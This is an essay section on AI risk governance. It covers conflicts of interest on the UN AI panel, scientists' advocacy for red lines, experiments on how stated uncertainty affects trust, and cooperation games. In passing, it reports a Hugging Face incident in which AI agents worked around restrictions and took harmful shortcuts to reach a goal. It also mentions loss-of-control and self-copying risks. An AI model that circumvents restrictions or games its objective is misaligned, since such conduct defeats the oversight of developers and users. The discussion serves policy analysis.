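A government that sets a limit by political decision still needs someone to describe the danger, and it will trust the description less if it suspects the writers want the limit. Some leaders of the AI assessments have publicly asked for red lines, and several members of the UN Panel work for companies that red lines would restrict. Some critics are less concerned with who wrote the reports than with how the reports describe AI, which they think holds companies less responsible than it should.

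### Assessors who signed the Global Call

Three people connect the assessments directly to the campaign.

| | Role in an assessment | Role in the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of the AI Safety Report from November 2023; co-chair of the UN Panel since March 2026 | Signed at the launch in September 2025 |
| Maria Ressa | Co-chair of the UN Panel since March 2026 | Signed, and announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025 |
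| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead of the AI Safety Report's first full edition, January 2025 | Signed; the website gives no date |

Bengio had led the AI Safety Report for nearly two years when he signed. Neither he nor Ressa had a role on the UN Panel until the General Assembly appointed them five months later, when their signatures were already public. On the public record, Bengio's leading roles on the report and the panel overlapped only briefly. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, a blog post about Bengio's appointments, Kahl (2026) found that his last documented term as chair of the AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and found no record of a renewal.

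The Call's deadline, the end of 2026, falls within the co-chairs' terms on the UN Panel, so they are leading an assessment of the evidence while a demand they signed is still open. The campaign's organisers have also suggested that the Panel publish a brief on red lines. If the Panel's members agreed to publish one, the co-chairs could recuse themselves from it, since Kahl says UN officials assessed candidates' interests before nomination and arranged recusals where necessary. But the rules for recusal deal with financial, professional and personal interests, and a signature on an open letter is an opinion.

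Some evidence suggests that the signatories kept their views out of the assessments. The 2026 AI Safety Report covered red lines in one row of a table, which included their limitations, and a chair who wanted to help the campaign could have asked for more. Ressa told journalists in July that 40 scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim". She called the UN Panel's report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. This overstates the agreement, because the Panel's position is that no member endorses every point.

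Suspicion can be costly even when it is unfounded. In the earlier example, a panel that warns in 80 percent of real cases and 20 percent of false ones raised an official's estimate of a danger from 10 to about 31 percent. Now suppose the official also thinks there is an even chance that the panel's leaders would have issued a warning whatever they found. The panel would then warn in 90 percent of real cases and 60 percent of false ones, and its warning raises the estimate only to about 14 percent:

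(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

The reports' hedges are more believable when they come from people who want a ban, because such people have little reason to invent doubts about the danger. An opponent of a ban who distrusts Bengio's warnings still has good reason to accept his report's statement that models could not reliably copy themselves.

### Bengio at the Security Council

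Bengio has briefed the UN Security Council about AI in two capacities. Before the September 2025 debate, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduced him as a professor and co-president of LawZero, the non-profit he founded. He briefed the Council again on 23 September 2026, two days after the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident. He was then the Panel's co-chair, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) described him that way.

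In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said frontier AI should require a licence, as medicines, aircraft and nuclear power do. He wanted developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it, and to carry liability insurance. He also said that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, which is close to a red line.

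Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and added that the future "remains uncertain and debated". The brief doesn't estimate when severe loss of control might happen, so "imminent" was his own judgement unless he meant only incidents like the one that summer. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, names only Bengio, but the line beneath it identifies him as the Panel's co-chair. A campaigner could easily make the mistake of attributing the call for licences to "the UN's AI panel".

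Ressa was more careful about this at the July press conference. When she said that citizens should pressure governments that fail to act, she told journalists she was "speaking not as a panel chair".

### Employers, donors and declarations of interest

Doubts about the UN Panel's independence also come from the opposite direction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, counted four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Although these four cannot outvote the rest, a few determined people can soften the wording when members write by broad consensus.

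Oweke also points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. This is awkward for campaigners because the September brief is the most useful document the UN Panel has given them.

Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI had to declare their interests to the UN, but the Panel has not published the declarations. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the practices of other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

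The July report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders but does not give amounts or conditions. Tucker and his co-authors wrote that these gaps and the missing declarations are a reason for itemised disclosure but "not evidence of capture". In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close links between the UN Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies the panel assesses.

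Tucker and his co-authors also asked why the Panel gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to inequality and the harms of existing systems. These priorities match the research interests of some of its best-known members. The critics say they do not doubt these members' integrity. They want the Panel to explain how it chooses topics, publish competing views where members disagree, and use calibrated language. They also noted that the Panel warns about companies testing their own systems but relies heavily on those companies' evidence. The critics disclose their own connections. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received Omidyar money.

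Kahl found that the British government had announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, without inviting competitors. Mila was to employ researchers and writers for the AI Safety Report. A British research programme whose advisory board Bengio had joined also granted LawZero up to £697,756. The government said the board does not help choose who gets grants, but did not answer a question in the House of Lords about how board members declared their interests. Kahl treats these as questions for the institutions rather than allegations against Bengio.

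Some campaigners find the UN Panel too timid. Manushya Foundation, which signed the Global Call, called the Panel's July report "toothless" and "a citation collage". It is unfair to criticise the report for making no recommendations, because the Panel's mandate forbids them, but the complaint also suggests that the co-chairs did not write the report the campaign wanted. Campaigners can quote it to show that the Panel is not their ally.

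### The honest broker and the duty to speak

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes research and leaves others to use it. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, and an honest broker sets out the range of options for others to choose from. Pielke compares them to locals helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. The advocate recommends a restaurant, the arbiter answers questions about particular ones, and the honest broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants.

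Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as if it followed from the science. He argues that this harms policy because opponents then attack the science when their real disagreement is about values. He also thinks a committee with varied members can act as an honest broker much more easily than one person.

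Bengio defended the UN Panel's mandate in similar terms in July. He said that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. He also said that he and Ressa are both active in policy outside the Panel because scientists' voices matter there. By Pielke's standard, Bengio's Security Council speech was advocacy but not stealthy, since nobody could have mistaken a demand for licences for a finding. Pielke's worry applies better to how others use scientists' roles in the assessments. The Global Call lists Bengio as chair of the AI Safety Report and Mindermann as its scientific lead, which gives a political demand some of the report's authority, even though the report was not allowed to make that demand.

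Other scholars think that experts who see a danger should say what to do about it. Michael Nelson and John Vucetich (2009), writing in *Conservation Biology*, argued that scientists are citizens first, and so have a responsibility to advocate as well as they can, openly and with reasons. Similarly, a doctor who finds a tumour also recommends treatment. The comparison is limited because a patient has usually chosen the doctor and both want the patient to get well, whereas governments disagree about how much economic benefit they would give up to reduce a risk from AI.

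Philosophers have a deeper objection to separating facts from values. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas developed the point in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Suppose an assessor has mixed evidence that a model helps novices make a pathogen. Reporting that the model helps may cause needless restrictions, while reporting that the evidence is insufficient may leave people unprotected. The assessor cannot choose between these conclusions without some view, however vague, about which error is worse.

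Hedging partly solves this problem, because an assessor can report how strong the evidence is and leave governments to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. But somebody still chooses which topics the report covers. At the same press conference, Bengio described his role as raising "a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". This warning does not recommend a policy, but it is likely to make listeners want one.

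An institution can combine the two positions more easily than a person can. A panel can stay silent on policy while its members speak for themselves, as long as audiences can tell whether the panel or a member is speaking. To keep this clear, chairs could decline to sign campaign texts while they serve, or campaigns could leave out their title. Either change would slightly reduce the campaigns' prestige but make the reports more useful to them.

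### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

Researchers have tested whether scientists lose credibility by taking sides, mostly in studies about climate change. John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known experiment, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, in 2017. They ran it in the summer of 2014, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Participants read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts.

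The six versions of the post ranged from a plain report of a finding to support for a specific policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that, in a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans, Wilson's credibility held up when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or supported limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he supported building more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly among the six versions.

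This is encouraging for scientists who want to speak out, but the experiment could have missed a small loss. If the team divided participants evenly, about 206 people read each post. That gives researchers a good chance of detecting a difference slightly larger than a quarter of a standard deviation, but an uncertain chance of detecting a smaller one. Participants also saw only one post by a stranger, whereas a panel's co-chair makes many statements that opponents can collect. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but warned scientists not to take them as "a green light".

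The nuclear result suggests that the policy matters more than the act of advocating. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues investigated this by varying the subject (flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather) and how controversial the scientist's proposed solution was. They also examined what people believed about the scientist's motives, since an audience may forgive a recommendation from someone who seems to want to help.

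In an opinion survey published in *Environmental Research Letters*, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2021) reported that majorities of German citizens, American citizens and climate scientists supported policy advocacy by climate researchers and expected more political engagement from them. The survey is good evidence that people approve of advocacy in principle, but weaker evidence of how they react to a scientist who advocates something they dislike.

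Later experiments on party politics found clearer losses of trust. In 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang published an experiment in which some participants learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement changed few opinions of either candidate. In another experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented academics with different political leanings. They rated the neutral academics most credible, and credibility fell steadily as the academics' political posts became stronger in either direction.

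Red lines are not identified with one political party, so these losses probably overstate what Bengio or Ressa risked by signing. The Global Call endorses no particular red line and is closest to Dr Wilson's posts urging action. The superintelligence statement, which Bengio also signed, asks for a specific and divisive ban, so the nuclear post is a better comparison for it. Zhang's study applies most directly to a standing body, because it shows that an institution can lose the trust of the people it most needs to convince while gaining little from those who already agree. None of these researchers tested the case that matters here, an official reading an assessment whose chair had signed a petition.

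### Whether the reports blame models instead of companies

Even a reader who trusts every member of the UN Panel could object to how they describe AI. Salvaggio (2026) compared four official definitions of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* and argued that they have gradually stopped mentioning the people who build it.

| Definition | Where a system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
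|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary" in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The UN Panel's definition says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI seem as if nobody made it, and that policies based on it will overlook the companies that build these systems. He also argues that warnings about extinction work as free advertising for powerful products. He acknowledges that in the same report the Panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, at least when discussing systems that influence people, but he thinks the definition undermines this.

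There is little evidence that definitions have such effects. The EU AI Act's definition also names no developer, yet other articles place detailed duties on providers and deployers of AI systems. Salvaggio's criticism is more useful as advice on drafting. The Beijing scientists wrote their red lines as things AI systems should not do, although a treaty can bind only governments and, through them, people and companies. The Global Call's organisers mostly avoid this problem by proposing to prohibit the "development" or "deployment" of certain systems, since only people can develop or deploy them.

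In October, Tucker and colleagues made a related argument about the brief on the Hugging Face incident. They asked why the UN Panel had chosen this case first and why its members treated it as a new kind of danger from AI agents. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They argue that the system worked as built, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal with no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its norms weakly.

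Tucker and his co-authors also object to the brief's language. The UN Panel's members wrote that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group, and compared some of the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in humans. The critics answer that such text reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context, and does not reveal intentions. The members had anticipated this objection and explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The critics think the members then forgot this disclaimer, and the members' use of "willingly" supports that view.

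But the two explanations are compatible. If a bus crashes because the company skipped maintenance, the company is responsible, and investigators still need to know how the brakes failed. If current training methods produce agents that work around restrictions, a careful company could have the same problem as a careless one. It is also hard to argue that Bengio wants to protect companies, since he told the Security Council that the race between them is a product of their own choices.

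For campaigners, the critics' most important claim is that liability for corporate misbehaviour "already suffices as grounds for action". This argument doesn't depend on any disputed probability, because a court can order a company to pay for damage it has caused without a forecast about superintelligence. The UN Panel's members also discuss liability, but they warn of difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to cover.

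The last problem is serious for the dangers on the red-line lists. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Compulsory insurance, which Bengio proposed, helps only up to the amount an insurer will cover, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no courts to hear claims.

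Liability and prohibition therefore suit different dangers. A campaigner can cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of corporate negligence and get broad agreement, even from people who think loss of control is a fantasy. But that argument supports compensation, audits and better security. To justify a ban on whole classes of AI, the campaigner needs the UN Panel's more serious interpretation of the incident, which these critics reject.

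### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the forecasts themselves because AI catastrophe has no past cases to learn from, an argument they develop in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter. A well-tested theory can make up for missing cases, as when astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but nobody has such a theory of human extinction by AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on people's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as feelings expressed as probabilities.

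Using forecasters with a good record on elections or wars does not solve the problem, because a record on common events is little evidence of skill with rare ones. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of possible disasters a 1 percent chance, and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. If the first forecaster is right, there is still about a 37 percent chance that 100 independent cases would pass without a disaster (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It would take about 300 cases to bring that chance below 5 percent. The two estimates can lead to opposite decisions about a ban, but there will never be 300 comparable cases of advanced AI to test them against.

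Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy, writing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that imposes a burdensome policy owes citizens an explanation, and a number without a method behind it is not an explanation. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

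Defenders of forecasts can reply that when a government permits a technology, it has already judged the danger small enough to accept, and an explicit estimate at least lets others criticise that judgement. This is a good reason to publish estimates and the reasoning behind them, but it does not make the estimates accurate, so it gives campaigners little help in defending a particular figure.

The UN Panel largely agrees with its sceptics on this question. The September brief says that some experts find extinction plausible and others dismiss it. Tucker and his co-authors quote its statement that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available", but complain that this apparently neutral position still serves to justify concern. In July, Bengio called himself agnostic about predictions that AI could soon improve itself, and advised decision-makers to choose policies that hold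 up in every plausible scenario, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Kapoor also helped to write the 2026 AI Safety Report, so he evidently does not object to expert assessment as such.

The objection therefore hurts campaigners who quote surveys of the chance of doom more than those who quote the assessments. It still limits the second group, because without a probability they can no longer show that the expected benefits of a ban outweigh its drawbacks. They have to argue from what AI systems have already done, from whether a mistake could be undone, or from who should have a say.

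Bengio used the last of these arguments in New York: "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". Companies that build dangerous systems impose risks on people who never agreed to them, so allowing these systems restricts freedom, just as banning them does. This answers part of the argument about legitimacy, but it only supports letting the public decide, not any particular decision. Reasonable people who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction can still accept a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or on chatbots that pretend to be human. A ban on self-improving AI is much harder to justify to someone who thinks the outcome it is meant to prevent will never happen.

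## How people and governments respond to stated uncertainty

In the dispute over AI red lines, supporters of a ban expect officials to trust experts more for admitting doubt, while opponents think doubt is a good reason to wait. Psychologists have tested how people react to stated uncertainty by showing randomly chosen groups the same finding with or without its hedges. Most of these experiments were about climate change, health or economic statistics, and nearly all the participants were members of the public. Economists have separately studied cooperation, using games in which groups must act together to avoid a loss.

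### Ranges and caveats

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, one group read that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group instead read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

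The table compares each group with people who read the figure alone. It gives the combined results of the four experiments as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A *d* of −0.55 means that a typical reader of the plain figure trusted it more than about 71 percent of those who read the caveat did. Among those who read the range, the share is 56 percent, close to the 50 percent that would mean no difference.

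The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the live BBC News website. Readers who saw a range considered the unemployment rate less certain, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change significantly. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues got a similar result with COVID-19 statistics in a 2023 study of 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Showing a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

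The comparison between words and numbers is not entirely fair, because the range showed how wrong the figure might be and the caveat didn't. Readers may have reacted to the missing information rather than to the wording. The experiments also concerned present-day facts, whereas the most contested statements about AI are forecasts.

Still, the results are a problem for the AI assessments, which mostly hedge in words. Readers may go on trusting the UN Panel but give little weight to a risk that its members call "poorly understood". The results also count against the idea that hedging earns trust, since neither format raised average trust in the source. Averages can hide differences between readers, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that in several studies 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty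 and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite.

In an experiment on forecasts, Lauren Howe and colleagues found that giving both a best and a worst case raised trust in scientists. As De Witte (2019) reports in *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, they showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise about four feet in a century. Some participants also read a worst case of seven feet, and others read both the worst case and a best case of one foot. Among those who read both cases, the share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher than among those who read only the four-foot estimate. According to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe's own account of the study, people who read both cases also thought sea level rise was a more serious problem.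 The worst case alone did not raise trust, so campaigners who quote only the most alarming end of a range may not see the same gain.

Half the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". The gain in trust disappeared, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than for the single estimate. The drop could easily be chance. If the six groups were about equal, each had roughly 200 people, and the difference between two groups has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The 7.9-point gain is imprecise for the same reason.

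The storm surge sentence cancelled the benefit of the range, even though it made the danger sound larger. That sentence closely resembles the UN Panel's refusal to estimate the likelihood of severe loss of control. Scientists can give a range where they have one, as the Panel did for the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but they cannot solve the problem by inventing limits they don't know.

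### Disagreement among experts

People react differently to a range than to a disagreement among experts, though both are forms of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty they tested. Disagreement among experts or in the evidence never had a positive main effect, and it had negative effects in 17 of the 48 publications. According to the review, ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, although its table lists one early study in which they made the source seem less expert. Admitted gaps in knowledge had mixed effects.

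These counts exaggerate the harm of reporting disagreement. In many of the 17 publications, the negative effect was that participants thought scientists were less certain, which is the correct conclusion from a report that scientists disagree. Gustafson and Rice also counted results without measuring how large the effects were.

In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) measured the effects of stated uncertainty and found them small. Disagreement slightly worsened attitudes towards the message (*d* = −0.12) but did not significantly affect the credibility of the message or its source. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09). Ranges and probabilities worsened attitudes by about as much as disagreement did (*d* = −0.15), contrary to the earlier review, though that estimate comes from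 only three studies. None of the three kinds of uncertainty significantly changed what people intended to do.

A campaigner who doesn't mention that experts are split on loss of control is probably leaving out the uncertainty that most hurts the campaign's case, but the likely gain is small. If a reader notices the omission, the campaigner could lose more than they gained.

People's reactions to expert disagreement also depend on how much they trust scientists. In one study in Gustafson and Rice's review, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60, 80 or 98 percent of experts agreed on an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion when nearly all the experts agreed. A distrustful official may find a panel that includes known sceptics of AI catastrophe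 more convincing than a unanimous one.

### What readers take probability words to mean

Readers can misunderstand a hedge even when they trust it. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from an IPCC report to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. They asked what probability the scientists meant by phrases such as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as a chance of at least 90 percent. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers printed beside the words.

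People with the table gave answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought answers closer to the definitions and helped people tell the terms apart, and this effect was much the same in every language. Many people still gave answers outside the printed range, however.

The AI Safety Report gives no fixed definition of "plausible", so one reader can take it to mean a 2 percent chance and another a 40 percent chance. If a government would support a ban when the chance of catastrophe was above 1 percent, both readers would support it. If the threshold were 10 percent, they would disagree about the ban without realising that they had read the word differently.

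Vague words may help campaigners, because people tend to overestimate risks that experts call unlikely. Where experts have a numerical estimate, including it would correct some of that overestimation. Adding an invented number beside "plausible" would only make the sentence look more precise.

### From belief in a consensus to support for a policy

When scientists agree, campaigners can report that agreement. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested such messages on 10,527 people. One group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A second group also read that 88 percent agree that climate change is a crisis, and a control group read neither message.

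| Outcome | Effect of the 97 percent message (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 |
| Worry about it | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believe, but it changed people's own beliefs only slightly and their support for action hardly at all. The data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it had the small effect the researchers expected, which is weak evidence either way.

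The participants came from convenience samples rather than representative ones. About two thirds had a degree, and before they read the message their average guess was that 85 percent of scientists agreed, so there was little for it to correct. The message worked better on people who started with lower estimates, including those on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists. Većkalov and colleagues also note that some earlier studies, mostly American, did find an effect on support for action.

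Campaigners for AI red lines have no figure like 97 percent. The closest may be the 78 percent of AI experts in Severin Field's survey who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the climate experiment, adding the 88 percent figure did not further increase belief, worry or support. The researchers suggest that people already knew roughly how many scientists agreed, and that 88 percent may have left too much room for doubt. If so, 78 percent agreement on a much vaguer statement would probably have even less effect.

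A campaign that convinces politicians of a scientific consensus on danger may therefore still have to persuade them that a ban is the right response. But people in a one-off experiment read a message for a minute or two, whereas a campaign can repeat its message for years and combine it with a specific proposal. Nobody has measured how that affects support for red lines.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

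*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

Headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read.

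This is useful to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which lists present harms and catastrophic dangers side by side. The experiments give little support to the frequent criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms of existing systems. However, the headlines were short and people answered immediately. Hoes and Gilardi also compared alarming news with no news, so their results cannot show whether a hedged warning works better or worse than an unhedged one.

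In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

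The change in opinion about society is fairly convincing, because participants answered the same question twice. The loss of confidence in testing is less convincing, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the second set may simply have drawn more sceptical answers.

The same researchers' main experiment is relevant to the criticism that the UN Panel describes AI agents too much like people. Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, written either in human terms, such as how models "think", or in mechanical terms. The wording had little or no effect on whom they held responsible for harm or on their other opinions about AI. This weakens the claim that human terms shift blame from companies to machines, at least after one reading. A report that agents "willingly" broke rules might have a stronger effect than an explanation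 of how chatbots work.

Opinions can move further at a live event, though the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. Among people with little prior knowledge, 60 percent had raised their estimates and nobody had lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them.

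Soares co-wrote the book, the audience chose to come, and there was no comparison group. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits the climate results, in which unfamiliar messages had larger effects, and suggests that campaigners will find it easier to persuade a politician who has never thought about AI risk than a ministry's AI specialist.

Campaigners have also tested which dangers to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents, in which immediate harms, such as damage to jobs and mental health, raised concern about AI. Campaigners can describe these harms with fewer hedges than they would need for loss of control, but the harms are a poor argument for most of the proposed red lines. Someone worried about losing a job to AI, for example, has no particular reason to want a ban on AI systems that copy themselves.

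None of these researchers reported how stating uncertainty changes support for a ban. A change could be hard to measure where support is already high. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73 percent of American adults wanted robust regulation of AI and 12 percent opposed strong regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and answering a poll commits people to nothing, so these figures are weak evidence of what people would give up for a ban.

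### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

An international prohibition also requires governments to trust one another to comply. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem with 400 students, who played in groups of ten for real money.

Each player had €11 to spend and another €20 at risk. Each could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the other ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each player, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

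Suppose the other nine players buy 15 chips each, or 135 in total. The tenth player can complete the 150 by buying 15 chips for €6 (ten at 10 cents and five at €1). Refusing would cost €15. This works even if nobody is generous, as long as each player believes that the others will do their part.

In a second version, the players knew they needed 150 chips but not how much they would lose if they fell short. The loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Even the smallest loss was greater than the €6 cost of cooperating, so buying the chips still made sense.

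In a third version, the loss was €15 again, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely. Once a group has at least 100 chips, one more reduces the chance of disaster by about 1 percentage point. To the player who buys it, that chip is worth

0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

An expensive chip costs €1, so each player is better off keeping the money. But the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group does worse if everyone keeps their money. In a fourth version, both the loss and the number of chips were uncertain.

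| Size of the loss | Chips needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Most groups avoided the loss |
| Uncertain | Known | Most groups avoided the loss |
| Known | Uncertain | Cooperation collapsed |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Cooperation collapsed |

Later experiments have confirmed that a known threshold matters, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. People in these experiments also cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none. A warning that a dangerous point exists somewhere is therefore better than a warning that things will gradually get worse, though it may not be enough.

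On this evidence, uncertainty about how bad loss of control would be is less of an obstacle to a treaty than uncertainty about which capabilities would lead to it. But the comparison with the second version holds only if governments think even the mildest outcome would be worse than giving up the banned technology. Many sceptics about AI risk think there may be no disaster at all, a possibility that version did not include.

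More research would not help much unless it narrowed the range a great deal. If the players knew that the number was between 125 and 175, an extra chip would be worth 35 cents, still far below the €1 price of an expensive chip. On these figures, the range would have to be narrower than about 16 chips before buying one made sense. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in a second paper, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), and found a similar dividing line, with players often avoiding disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never when it was large.

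If governments set a limit for AI by political decision, as they do for speed, everyone would know what counted as a breach. But players in the game lost their money automatically if they missed the threshold, whereas a company that slightly exceeded a treaty's limit might cause no harm. To create the same incentive to comply, other governments would have to detect the breach through inspections and impose a penalty large enough to replace the automatic loss.

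A much larger danger could also restore the incentive. In the version with an uncertain threshold, a loss of more than €95 per player would make even an expensive chip worth buying. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. It cites opinion polls and expert warnings as signs of this change, but acknowledges that greater concern does not necessarily change policy. Governments that believed in a real chance of extinction might cooperate even without knowing where the threshold was, but experts disagree about whether there is such a chance.

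In the game, the students' chips were added together, so one player could make up for another who gave too little. Countries could not make up for one another's breaches in this way if a single uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone. If ten developers each independently had a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all ten would comply would be about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### How far the results apply to diplomats

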